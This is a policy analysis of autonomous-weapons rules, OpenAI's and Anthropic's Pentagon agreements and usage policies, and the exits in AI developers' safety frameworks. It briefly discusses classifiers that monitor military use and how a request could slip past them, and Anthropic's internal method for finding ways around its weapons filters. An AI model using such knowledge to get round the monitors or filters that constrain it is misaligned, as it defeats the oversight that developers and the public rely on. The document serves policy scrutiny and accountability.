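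Campaigners against autonomous weapons favor the phrase "meaningful human control". *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) reports that the US government has consistently opposed it because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons get. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on these weapons. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

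"Human responsibility" is much easier to agree on. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that states in the same series of talks agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for the use of force "must be retained". Governments that want to ban autonomous weapons and those building them can both accept this wording, because it doesn't settle whether a person has to approve each attack.

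Horowitz gives the example of a future drone aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft finds the bombers and fires without further human approval, and the commander who authorized the mission is responsible. If the aircraft mistook an airliner for a bomber and attacked it, an inquiry could hold the commander responsible afterward. That would satisfy "human responsibility", even though nobody approved an attack on that plane or could have prevented it.

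Horowitz replies that this is already normal. When a pilot launches certain existing missiles, a human has authorized the use of force but may be unable to call the missile back. That is a good reason not to assume that an autonomous weapon leaves nobody in charge. Still, naming a responsible commander does little to prevent the mistake and may not lead to punishment, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge and this commander never meant to attack an airliner.

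### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, although software may find, track and prioritize targets.

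Developers must design both kinds so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule covers what the design makes possible. The directive separately requires the armed services to train operators to exercise that judgment, and the people who use the weapons to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Astral Codex Ten quotes the government's explanation that it is "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. Horowitz adds that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop".

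Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions. The directive also requires minimizing failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

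Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Pentagon official claims that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Horowitz considers this a common myth. The official also says that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, which is closer to what the directive requires.

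Some weapons need approval from senior officials as well as the usual checks.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, and targets only equipment | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel, and targets only equipment | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
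| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that targets people | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

Three officials conduct each of the two reviews, the first before development and the second before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantially changed version of an approved weapon needs a new review.

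Any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive neither defines "urgent" nor limits how long a waiver lasts. A waiver would leave the basic rule on human judgment in force but remove the review in which senior officials verify that a weapon follows it.

The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and systems that aren't weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets to analysts arguably belongs in the last group. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

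### The rewrite and the Senate's version

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That set a deadline of September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so it is worth checking that the 2023 edition is still current before relying on it. The order also keeps commanders at every level "personally accountable", according to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026). However, a commander can be accountable for an attack without having approved its target.

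A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had warned in March that Hegseth's January memo "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. That warning was probably premature, because the Pentagon was still citing the directive as its policy in June.

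Congress may put some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase is as vague as Altman's, but the draft adds specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators must be able to supervise the system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. NOTUS objects that the bill still doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. The Senate text was still the committee's version in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills.

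### OpenAI's weapons clause

OpenAI has described its limit on weapons in three ways. When Altman announced the Pentagon deal, he said OpenAI's principles require "human responsibility for the use of force". The next day OpenAI published a red line against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Under the contract language in the same post, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this limit applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

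Altman's principle covers every use of force, but a fully autonomous weapon can satisfy it if some commander is responsible for the result. The red line has no exceptions. The contract clause is stronger than Altman's principle because it forbids something, but it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The published contract language doesn't mention "human responsibility".

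The condition creates a serious problem because the 2023 directive requires human *judgment* and never uses the phrase "human control". Days after OpenAI signed, American diplomats in Geneva were refusing to accept that phrase. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no policy requires human control of conventional weapons, so the ban never applies to them. Nuclear weapons are different because a 2022 policy review, quoted by Horowitz, promises to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about their use.

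OpenAI could reply that a court should avoid an interpretation that leaves the clause with almost no effect. The next sentence of the contract cites the directive, so "human control" may be a loose reference to the directive's standard on judgment. This interpretation is more sensible, but it still makes the clause only as strong as Pentagon policy.

| If Pentagon policy requires | OpenAI's model may not independently direct |
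|---|---|
| An operator to approve every target | Any autonomous weapon that attacks without that approval |
| A commander to authorize the mission | An autonomous weapon that no commander has authorized |
| Someone to take responsibility afterward | Hardly any autonomous weapon |
| Nothing, and no law does either | No restriction |

Requiring a commander to authorize the mission is closest to Horowitz's account of the directive. On that account, the clause would allow OpenAI's model to direct the drone aircraft that attacks bombers without further human approval. Even if the contract preserves the February 2026 policy, as OpenAI maintains, that policy allowed autonomous weapons.

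The words "independently direct" narrow the ban further. If the model picks a target and an officer approves it, the Pentagon can say the model didn't act independently. Shoker expects OpenAI to allow its models in an autonomous weapon system as long as they don't "direct" it.

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the clause. It contends that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning the model runs on the weapon itself. Under this agreement the models run only in the cloud, on remote servers, so OpenAI concludes that they can't power such weapons.

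This argument works well for some weapons. Horowitz expects American forces in the Indo-Pacific to fight without reliable communications, and electronic warfare in Ukraine has disrupted remotely piloted systems. A drone that has lost its connection can't use a model in a data center, so cloud-only deployment excludes some of the autonomous weapons the military most wants.

Keeping the AI in the cloud doesn't rule out its use in weapons that stay connected. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone much as a remote human pilot does. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't mention where the software runs. A cloud model could also choose targets before launch and send the coordinates to a missile that needs no further input. If nobody checked the coordinates, the model and missile together would have selected and attacked a target without an operator's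 involvement.

A better argument for the cloud is that it lets OpenAI monitor use. The company says it will run classifiers, automated filters that look for forbidden uses, to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. These filters could catch a blatant request. But if the model receives photographs of 40 trucks and a request to rank them by threat, a classifier may not be able to detect whether the ranking will go to an analyst or straight to a drone.

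### The drone-swarm trial

The cloud-only restriction covers the classified agreement but not OpenAI's open models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Two weeks before the agreement, these models were part of a Pentagon drone project.

In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a $100 million competition for software that lets a commander control a swarm of drones by voice. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month contest in five phases, starting with software development and leading to real-world tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies the Pentagon selected. Bloomberg Law names Applied Intuition as the leader of one team.

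Two people familiar with the effort told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. According to Shoker, an OpenAI spokesperson said any use of the open models in the trial would have to comply with the company's usage policy.

On that description, the model wouldn't "independently direct" the drones, because a commander would decide what they do. But the model could still cause a wrongful attack by mistranslating an order. If the commander orders a strike on the second of two trucks and the model's instruction covers both, the drones will be told to strike a truck the commander didn't choose. The commander could catch the error if the system displayed the instruction and waited for confirmation, but it is unclear whether any team planned this.

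Shoker argues that the usage policy can be read in more than one way here, because the model looks like a speech tool on its own but like a component of a weapon when the reader considers the whole process of finding and attacking a target.

Anthropic also entered the competition. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, Anthropic proposed that Claude translate a commander's orders and coordinate the drones, without making targeting or weapons decisions. People would be able to monitor the system and shut it down, which would put a human on the loop. Anthropic didn't win, but its proposed role for Claude seems at least as broad as the one Bloomberg's sources described for OpenAI.

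### Anthropic's reliability argument

The proposal is consistent with the position of Anthropic, which objects to fully autonomous weapons only while models remain too unreliable for them. In his February 26 statement, Amodei added that the "proper guardrails" don't exist yet. He specified no acceptable error rate, test or outside judge, so Anthropic would decide for itself when the technology was ready. He also wrote that the company had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

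Shoker objects that this position could eventually permit weapons that existing US policy forbids. That seems mistaken if Horowitz is right about the policy, because the directive already permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review. On that reading, Anthropic was asking in February for a stricter limit than the Pentagon's own, which may also help explain why the two sides fought over a request that Shoker regards as the status quo. Shoker's broader complaint is still sound, because a commitment that depends on reliability can change for reasons outsiders can't check.

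There are also reasons besides reliability to involve people. Astral Codex Ten observes that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to shoot at protesters, and that a robotic force that always obeys would remove this restraint. More reliable robots wouldn't restore it, since they would also carry out illegal orders more reliably. Amodei comes close to this point when he writes that autonomous weapons can't be relied on for the "critical judgment" of professional troops, but he presents this as a problem that proper oversight could solve.

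### A hypothetical: ten reviewers and 6,000 targets

In a hypothetical case, a military uses an AI system to propose targets, and one of ten officers has to review and approve each target before an attack. Each officer works an eight-hour shift without a break, so together they have 4,800 minutes. If the system proposes 1,000 targets, they can spend 4.8 minutes on each, but if it proposes 6,000, they have only 48 seconds.

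| Term | 1,000 targets, 4.8 minutes each | 6,000 targets, 48 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| Human accountability | Yes, if someone investigates mistakes | The same, though it is harder to blame the reviewer |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes in form |
| Human on the loop | Only if someone also monitors the attacks | Only if someone also monitors the attacks |
| Human in the loop | Yes | Yes |
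| Appropriate human judgment | Plausible for simple targets | Doubtful, but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate |
| Meaningful human control | Possible, with good information | Probably not |

The officers' workload grows sixfold, but "human responsibility" and "human in the loop" apply as well as before. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong, the officers would have to find 600 mistakes among 6,000 targets in the time they previously had to find 100 among 1,000. Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify people as targets, had a reported error rate of 10%. The Lieber Institute's article describes operators who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's proposals and often served as a rubber stamp.

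Because an officer approves every target, the Pentagon could classify the weapons in both cases as semi-autonomous. They would then need no senior review under the directive, and OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to them. The directive requires that operators keep control over the selection of targets, and an officer who approves one every 48 seconds arguably isn't selecting anything. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision.

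The smaller number is realistic, since NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites Claude's use in that war and argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military work, rather than autonomy. The hypothetical supports this, because the officers' judgment can become a formality without anyone deploying an autonomous weapon.

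More time wouldn't prevent every mistake. Early in the war, the United States struck a girls' school that it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer with 4.8 minutes and the same data might well have approved the strike, but a recent photograph of the building might have prevented it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) recommends that militaries turn general principles into testable requirements, such as acceptable error rates, before they invite bids. A limit on targets per reviewer would be easy to test, and so would a rule that reviewers check each target against a second, recent source.

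## Reading usage policies and safety frameworks for exceptions and exits

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using Claude for "battlefield management", yet the US military used Claude in Maven, its targeting system, during the 2026 war with Iran. The policy also lets Anthropic agree on different restrictions with government customers, which may reconcile the ban with this use. Someone who read only the list of bans would misjudge what the military can do with the model.

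The main thing to look for in a usage policy, which binds customers, is an exception that lets a favored customer do what the rule forbids. Safety frameworks bind the developer, so the reader looks for an exit that releases the developer from its own duty. Companies usually disclose these exceptions and exits, but rarely in the sentence that states the rule.

### What the policies forbid, and for whom

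OpenAI and Anthropic both brought revised policies into force in November 2026. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI, effective November 20 | Anthropic, effective November 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" | No use to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", or for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" software |
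| Surveillance | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private information without their authorization | No tracking a person "without that person's consent", including "through analysis of previously collected data" |
| Government customers | No national security, law enforcement or intelligence use "without our review and approval" | Contracts with "certain governmental customers" may "tailor use restrictions" |
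| Who grants exceptions | OpenAI, "case-by-case" | Anthropic, if safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment" |
| Stated limits on exceptions | Three, covering human judgment, mass domestic surveillance and evading oversight | None beyond adequate restrictions and safeguards |
| Resellers | Platforms that give others direct access to the models need prior approval | Covers customers of cloud providers and authorized resellers |

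Anthropic's surveillance ban is stricter than anything in OpenAI's published contract language. It covers the analysis of data already collected, so an agency couldn't escape it by defining "surveillance" as acquisition only. But the ban may never apply to a government customer, because Anthropic can replace it by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already had this exception in June 2024, before the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

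The policy doesn't limit which restrictions the exception can remove. Anthropic's two red lines, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, come from the company's statements and negotiating position, and the policy doesn't present them as limits that no contract can remove. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supports "all lawful uses of AI for national security" apart from those two. The company was therefore defending these two limits against the Pentagon, not the policy's long list of weapons bans. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols as It Waits to Find Out* cites a Semafor report that Anthropic was willing to make a further exception for missile defense, in which Claude might help shoot down incoming missiles autonomously.

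OpenAI's exception is broader in that the company can waive "certain restrictions" without identifying them. The exception does not exclude even the practices that OpenAI's privacy rules say customers may "never" engage in, such as real-time biometric identification in public. An approved use "may require written terms", which implies that some may not. The exception is narrower in that all customers must still comply with OpenAI's requirements on human judgment in high-stakes decisions, and with its bans on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight.

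Those requirements are in a separate document, the OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships. In it, OpenAI refuses to support domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". "Unconstrained" leaves the same gap here as in the February contract language. The definition also covers retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and that part is firmer. If the military command in the earlier example identified people at an antiwar rally to punish them, the definition would apply even if the search had a legal basis.

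The principles state their limits on weapons more openly than OpenAI's red line does. They bar systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but they don't require a person to decide on "every discrete system action". People have to decide what kinds of target the system may attack, where and for how long. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", so the principles could allow a commander to send a drone aircraft to attack enemy bombers within a set area. But they also require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warn about reviewers who lack the capacity to assess what a system proposes. That description fits the officers who had 48 seconds per target well, and no published contract language addresses the problem as directly.

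OpenAI expects its decisions under the principles to build up like "case law". Lawyers can read case law, but OpenAI promises to share these precedents only "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, so outsiders will see the general rule without the decisions that show what it means in practice.

It is also unclear whether any of this applies to OpenAI's main Pentagon agreement, which the parties signed about nine months before the policy took effect. OpenAI says "all customers and uses" must comply. The contract may require this, or OpenAI may be describing a rule for new deals.

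### Resellers and downloaded models

A usage policy can apply to a government that buys through a reseller if each contract passes the policy on. Anthropic's terms for customers who buy through Carahsoft, which resells software to US agencies, allow them to use Anthropic's services only if they comply with its usage policy.

Models that anyone can download are harder to control. Both companies enforce their policies mainly by limiting or ending access, but they can't end access to a model file on a customer's own computer. OpenAI told reporters that its open models in the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial had to comply with its usage policy, but it had no obvious way to monitor compliance.

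For open models, the rules usually come with the license. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. But Meta had announced in November 2024 that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, an exception that someone reading only the policy would again have missed. Other developers' bans have been narrower. xAI's policy of January 2025 singled out biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Google's policy on generative AI, as of December 2024, banned tracking people without their consent but allowed Google to make exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm. All of these companies can change their policies, so a policy's wording is evidence only of the rules at its date.

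### Enforcement against a government customer

When it announced its Pentagon deal, OpenAI criticized other laboratories for having "relied primarily on usage policies as their primary safeguards" in national security work. The criticism is partly fair, because to enforce a usage policy, a company has to notice a violation and then be willing to lose a powerful customer. At least two companies have nonetheless enforced their usage policies against governments.

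The clearest case concerns Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and announced on September 25 that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

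Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer during a war, but only after journalists had exposed the program. It relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data, which was proper but also explains why it hadn't found the problem itself. Its other work for the Israeli government continued. Cutting off a service can stop its future use, but it can't undo the surveillance or prevent the customer from moving its data to another provider.

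The other case is a refusal by Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a Semafor report that Anthropic's ban on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic could have used its government exception to give these agencies what they wanted, but their complaints suggest that it didn't. This was arguably a more effective use of the policy than Microsoft's because it prevented the work instead of interrupting it. According to the report, it also strained Anthropic's relationship with the administration, several months before the Pentagon threatened to blacklist the company.

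### Five exits in Anthropic's safety framework

Safety frameworks need to be read differently because the developer writes the rules, interprets them and decides whether it has followed them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, links to the published frameworks in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good one to practice on because it is long and current, and it states its exits unusually openly. The quotations below come from version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board.

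| Exit | Anthropic's clause | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to amend | Changes are "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" | Anthropic has to publish and log each change by its effective date |
| Undefined threshold | Requires "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Anthropic has to publish its reasoning, with redactions |
| Release if competitors catch up | Delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | None outside the company |
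| Approval by the executives who are bound | The chief executive and another officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate | The board and the LTBT also have to approve in some cases |
| Duty relabelled as a goal | Safety goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Anthropic grades its own progress in public |

Anthropic can amend the document, so any promise in it may last only until the next version. The LTBT has a right to be consulted but can't block a change, and Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some made the framework stricter. In April, Anthropic gave the LTBT the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

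The Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and also proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can report suspected violations to someone other than that officer, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and a third party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a risk assessment without evaluating whether they should have approved it.

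### When a competitor's conduct releases Anthropic

The competitor exit is the hardest to understand because Anthropic splits it across scenarios in an appendix. Suppose the company is about to finish a "highly capable" model, roughly meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors are close, and it has strong evidence that *all* of them can make such an argument, it has to match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. But if three competitors are close and one of them can't make that argument, neither duty to delay applies. A third commitment, to copy a competitor's safeguards when they are better and affordable, requires "a significant effort" but no delay.

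The framework therefore requires the least of Anthropic when it is in a close race with a reckless rival, which may be when the public most needs precautions. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that would rather not stop. Anthropic is also the one that judges how close and how careful its competitors are.

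If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its report has to describe the competition and the benefits of continuing. If that comparison plays "a major role", a term the policy doesn't define, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve.

### A vague threshold that Anthropic crossed

Much can depend on the definition of a technical term such as "highly capable." One way to meet that threshold is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold was meant to capture progress that speeds up further progress. A reader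 could also describe this clarification as narrowing the threshold as the company approached it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic reported meeting the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". A day earlier, the company's technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the technical report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

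The loose wording favored caution here because "expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast, whereas a test that counted only observed results would have let it wait. Still, outsiders will find the practical effect hard to determine. The duties to delay apply when Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and they also depend on what it believes about its competitors.

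On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." The framework permits such a delay in any circumstances. The delay is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up time for safety when no rule requires it, but outsiders can't predict from "not satisfied" what would happen in January.

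### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similar exits. The April 2025 edition required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but set no numerical threshold. The chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, though a board committee could reverse it. OpenAI could also relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. This exit is better designed than Anthropic's in one respect, because the public would learn when OpenAI used it.

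Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that a new edition of the framework was on the way. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so, and required stronger safeguards. Constantin reports that new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost, so the framework had a practical effect. Anyone judging the release still needs to know which edition applied on the day, because a developer that rewrites a standard while applying it can change what a model must do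 to pass.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has looser terms for responding to competitors. The February 2025 version presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not require a confirmed event or an announcement before Google could decline to adopt them. An internal governance body decided whether the company's case for a model's safety was adequate.

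### Comparing an old version with a new one

When comparing two versions, it helps to mark every "will", "must" and "prohibited" in the old text, then look for each of those duties in the new one. Starting with the new version makes it easy to miss what was removed. It's best to read the company's summary last, because summaries tend to give the purpose of a change and leave out its effect. For example, OpenAI's changelog describes the January 2024 revision as making its policies "clearer" and adding "service-specific guidance", but doesn't mention that the revision removed the ban on military use.

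Even an accurate summary can understate a change. In May 2025, Anthropic amended what it called a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders stealing a model (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it activated that standard for the first time. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the threats it was most worried about didn't depend on theft. This explanation may be right, but the timing is a reason to read the footnote. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its small updates, but lists none for the complete rewrite of February 2026, where a comparison would have been most useful, though also hardest to produce.

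The next table applies the method to three well-known changes.

| Change | What the company removed | What it put in its place | What stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | A ban on "military and warfare" uses | A ban on developing or using weapons and on harming people | The weapons ban, with national security uses by approval and case-by-case exceptions |
| Google, February 2025 | A pledge not to pursue certain weapons and surveillance | A promise of appropriate human oversight and respect for international law | The general promise, plus the "should not" clause reported in Google's Pentagon deal |
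| Anthropic, February 2026 | A promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Public goals, risk reports and duties that depend on competitors | Version 3.4, with the same structure |

OpenAI's change allowed some military work that the old policy had banned. Under the new policy, an army could use the company's models to plan the delivery of spare parts, as long as the task didn't involve weapons or harm anyone. OpenAI told reporters that some national security uses fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That was a real reason to narrow a ban that covered defensive work. But Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the timing, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza, and said the new language "remains vague". OpenAI has since made its policy more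 specific. The version of its *Usage policies* saved in October 2025 required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the November 2026 version added law enforcement.

Google's old pledge was narrower than people tend to remember. It ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Software that helped a drone recognize vehicles might have fallen outside the first limit, since recognizing vehicles has many purposes. When Google dropped the pledge, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. This is an argument for working with the military, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't have kept a narrower ban, as OpenAI had done a year earlier.

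### Anthropic's move from a promise to goals

Anthropic changed the most explicit promise of the three. In the old text, which Gizmodo quotes, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, confirms that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't implement adequate protections in time. Gizmodo, quoting the company, describes the goals in the new version as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

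Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. The company made the change on the same day that the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum to loosen its restrictions on military use. Gizmodo found it hard not to connect the two, but Anthropic denied any link. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the denial some support, because it contains a goal written for the new framework and dated February 19, five days before the ultimatum. That rules out a rewrite in response to the ultimatum itself, though the two sides had been negotiating for months.

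The old promise was hedged too, because it relied on "acceptable", which is no easier to measure than "strong argument". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of May 2025, if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were. So a missing safeguard didn't always mean an immediate stop. The rewrite removed the commitment to keep Anthropic's own risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Outsiders couldn't easily have proved a breach of that commitment, but employees, journalists and customers could at least have accused the company of one.

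Some of the new goals are more precise than the old duty. For example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reported reaching the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The company assessed its own result and could have modified the goal if it had been failing, but a goal with a deadline and a comparison gives an outsider more to check than a duty to keep risks "acceptable".

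### Shoker on "optionality", and the case for flexible standards

Sarah Shoker, the former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, says military usage policies are vague and change often, which she thinks is useful to company leaders because it lets them "preserve 'optionality'", meaning the freedom to decide later. OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021, and she found the language that replaced the ban in 2024 "light on specifics, to put it mildly". She wants companies to be more forthright with the public and with their own employees, some of whom had asked her whether "lawful purposes" was a strong enough protection.

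Her account deserves weight because colleagues often asked her for feedback on these policies. It is weaker as evidence of motive, since she writes that she is giving her opinion and drawing only on public reporting, and she doesn't describe a meeting at which anyone chose a vague word to keep a deal possible. Her claim about the effect doesn't depend on motive, because a company that can approve national security uses case by case has kept its options open either way.

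She also suggests watching for assurances that a technology isn't for "offensive" or "kinetic" purposes ("kinetic" is military jargon for physical force). Google described its object detection software for the Pentagon as "non-offensive" in 2018. Such software can find the truck that a missile then destroys, so the label describes only one component of the system. OpenAI now rejects the distinction between offense and defense in its principles because the same capability can serve either, a position that is more honest than the old assurance but also more permissive.

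The case for flexible standards is stronger than this history might suggest. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It used the extra time to improve the tests, and argued that the deadline had encouraged rushed work. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as forbidding this without an amendment. In both cases, rigid rules would have led to worse testing. Strict usage policies can cause similar problems. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, its blanket limits on political content had obstructed policy research and civic education, so the company replaced them with bans on deception and voter targeting.

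After missing the three-month deadline, though, Anthropic extended the interval to six months. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but a company that loosens each rule after breaking it will always comply with its current rules. One safeguard is to disclose the breach when announcing the new rule, as Anthropic did here. Another is to separate flexibility about methods from flexibility about the duty itself. A developer can keep the right to choose better tests and still promise not to release a model that fails them. Uncertainty about future science is a good reason for flexibility about methods, but the February 2026 rewrite also changed the duty itself, with competition as the justification.

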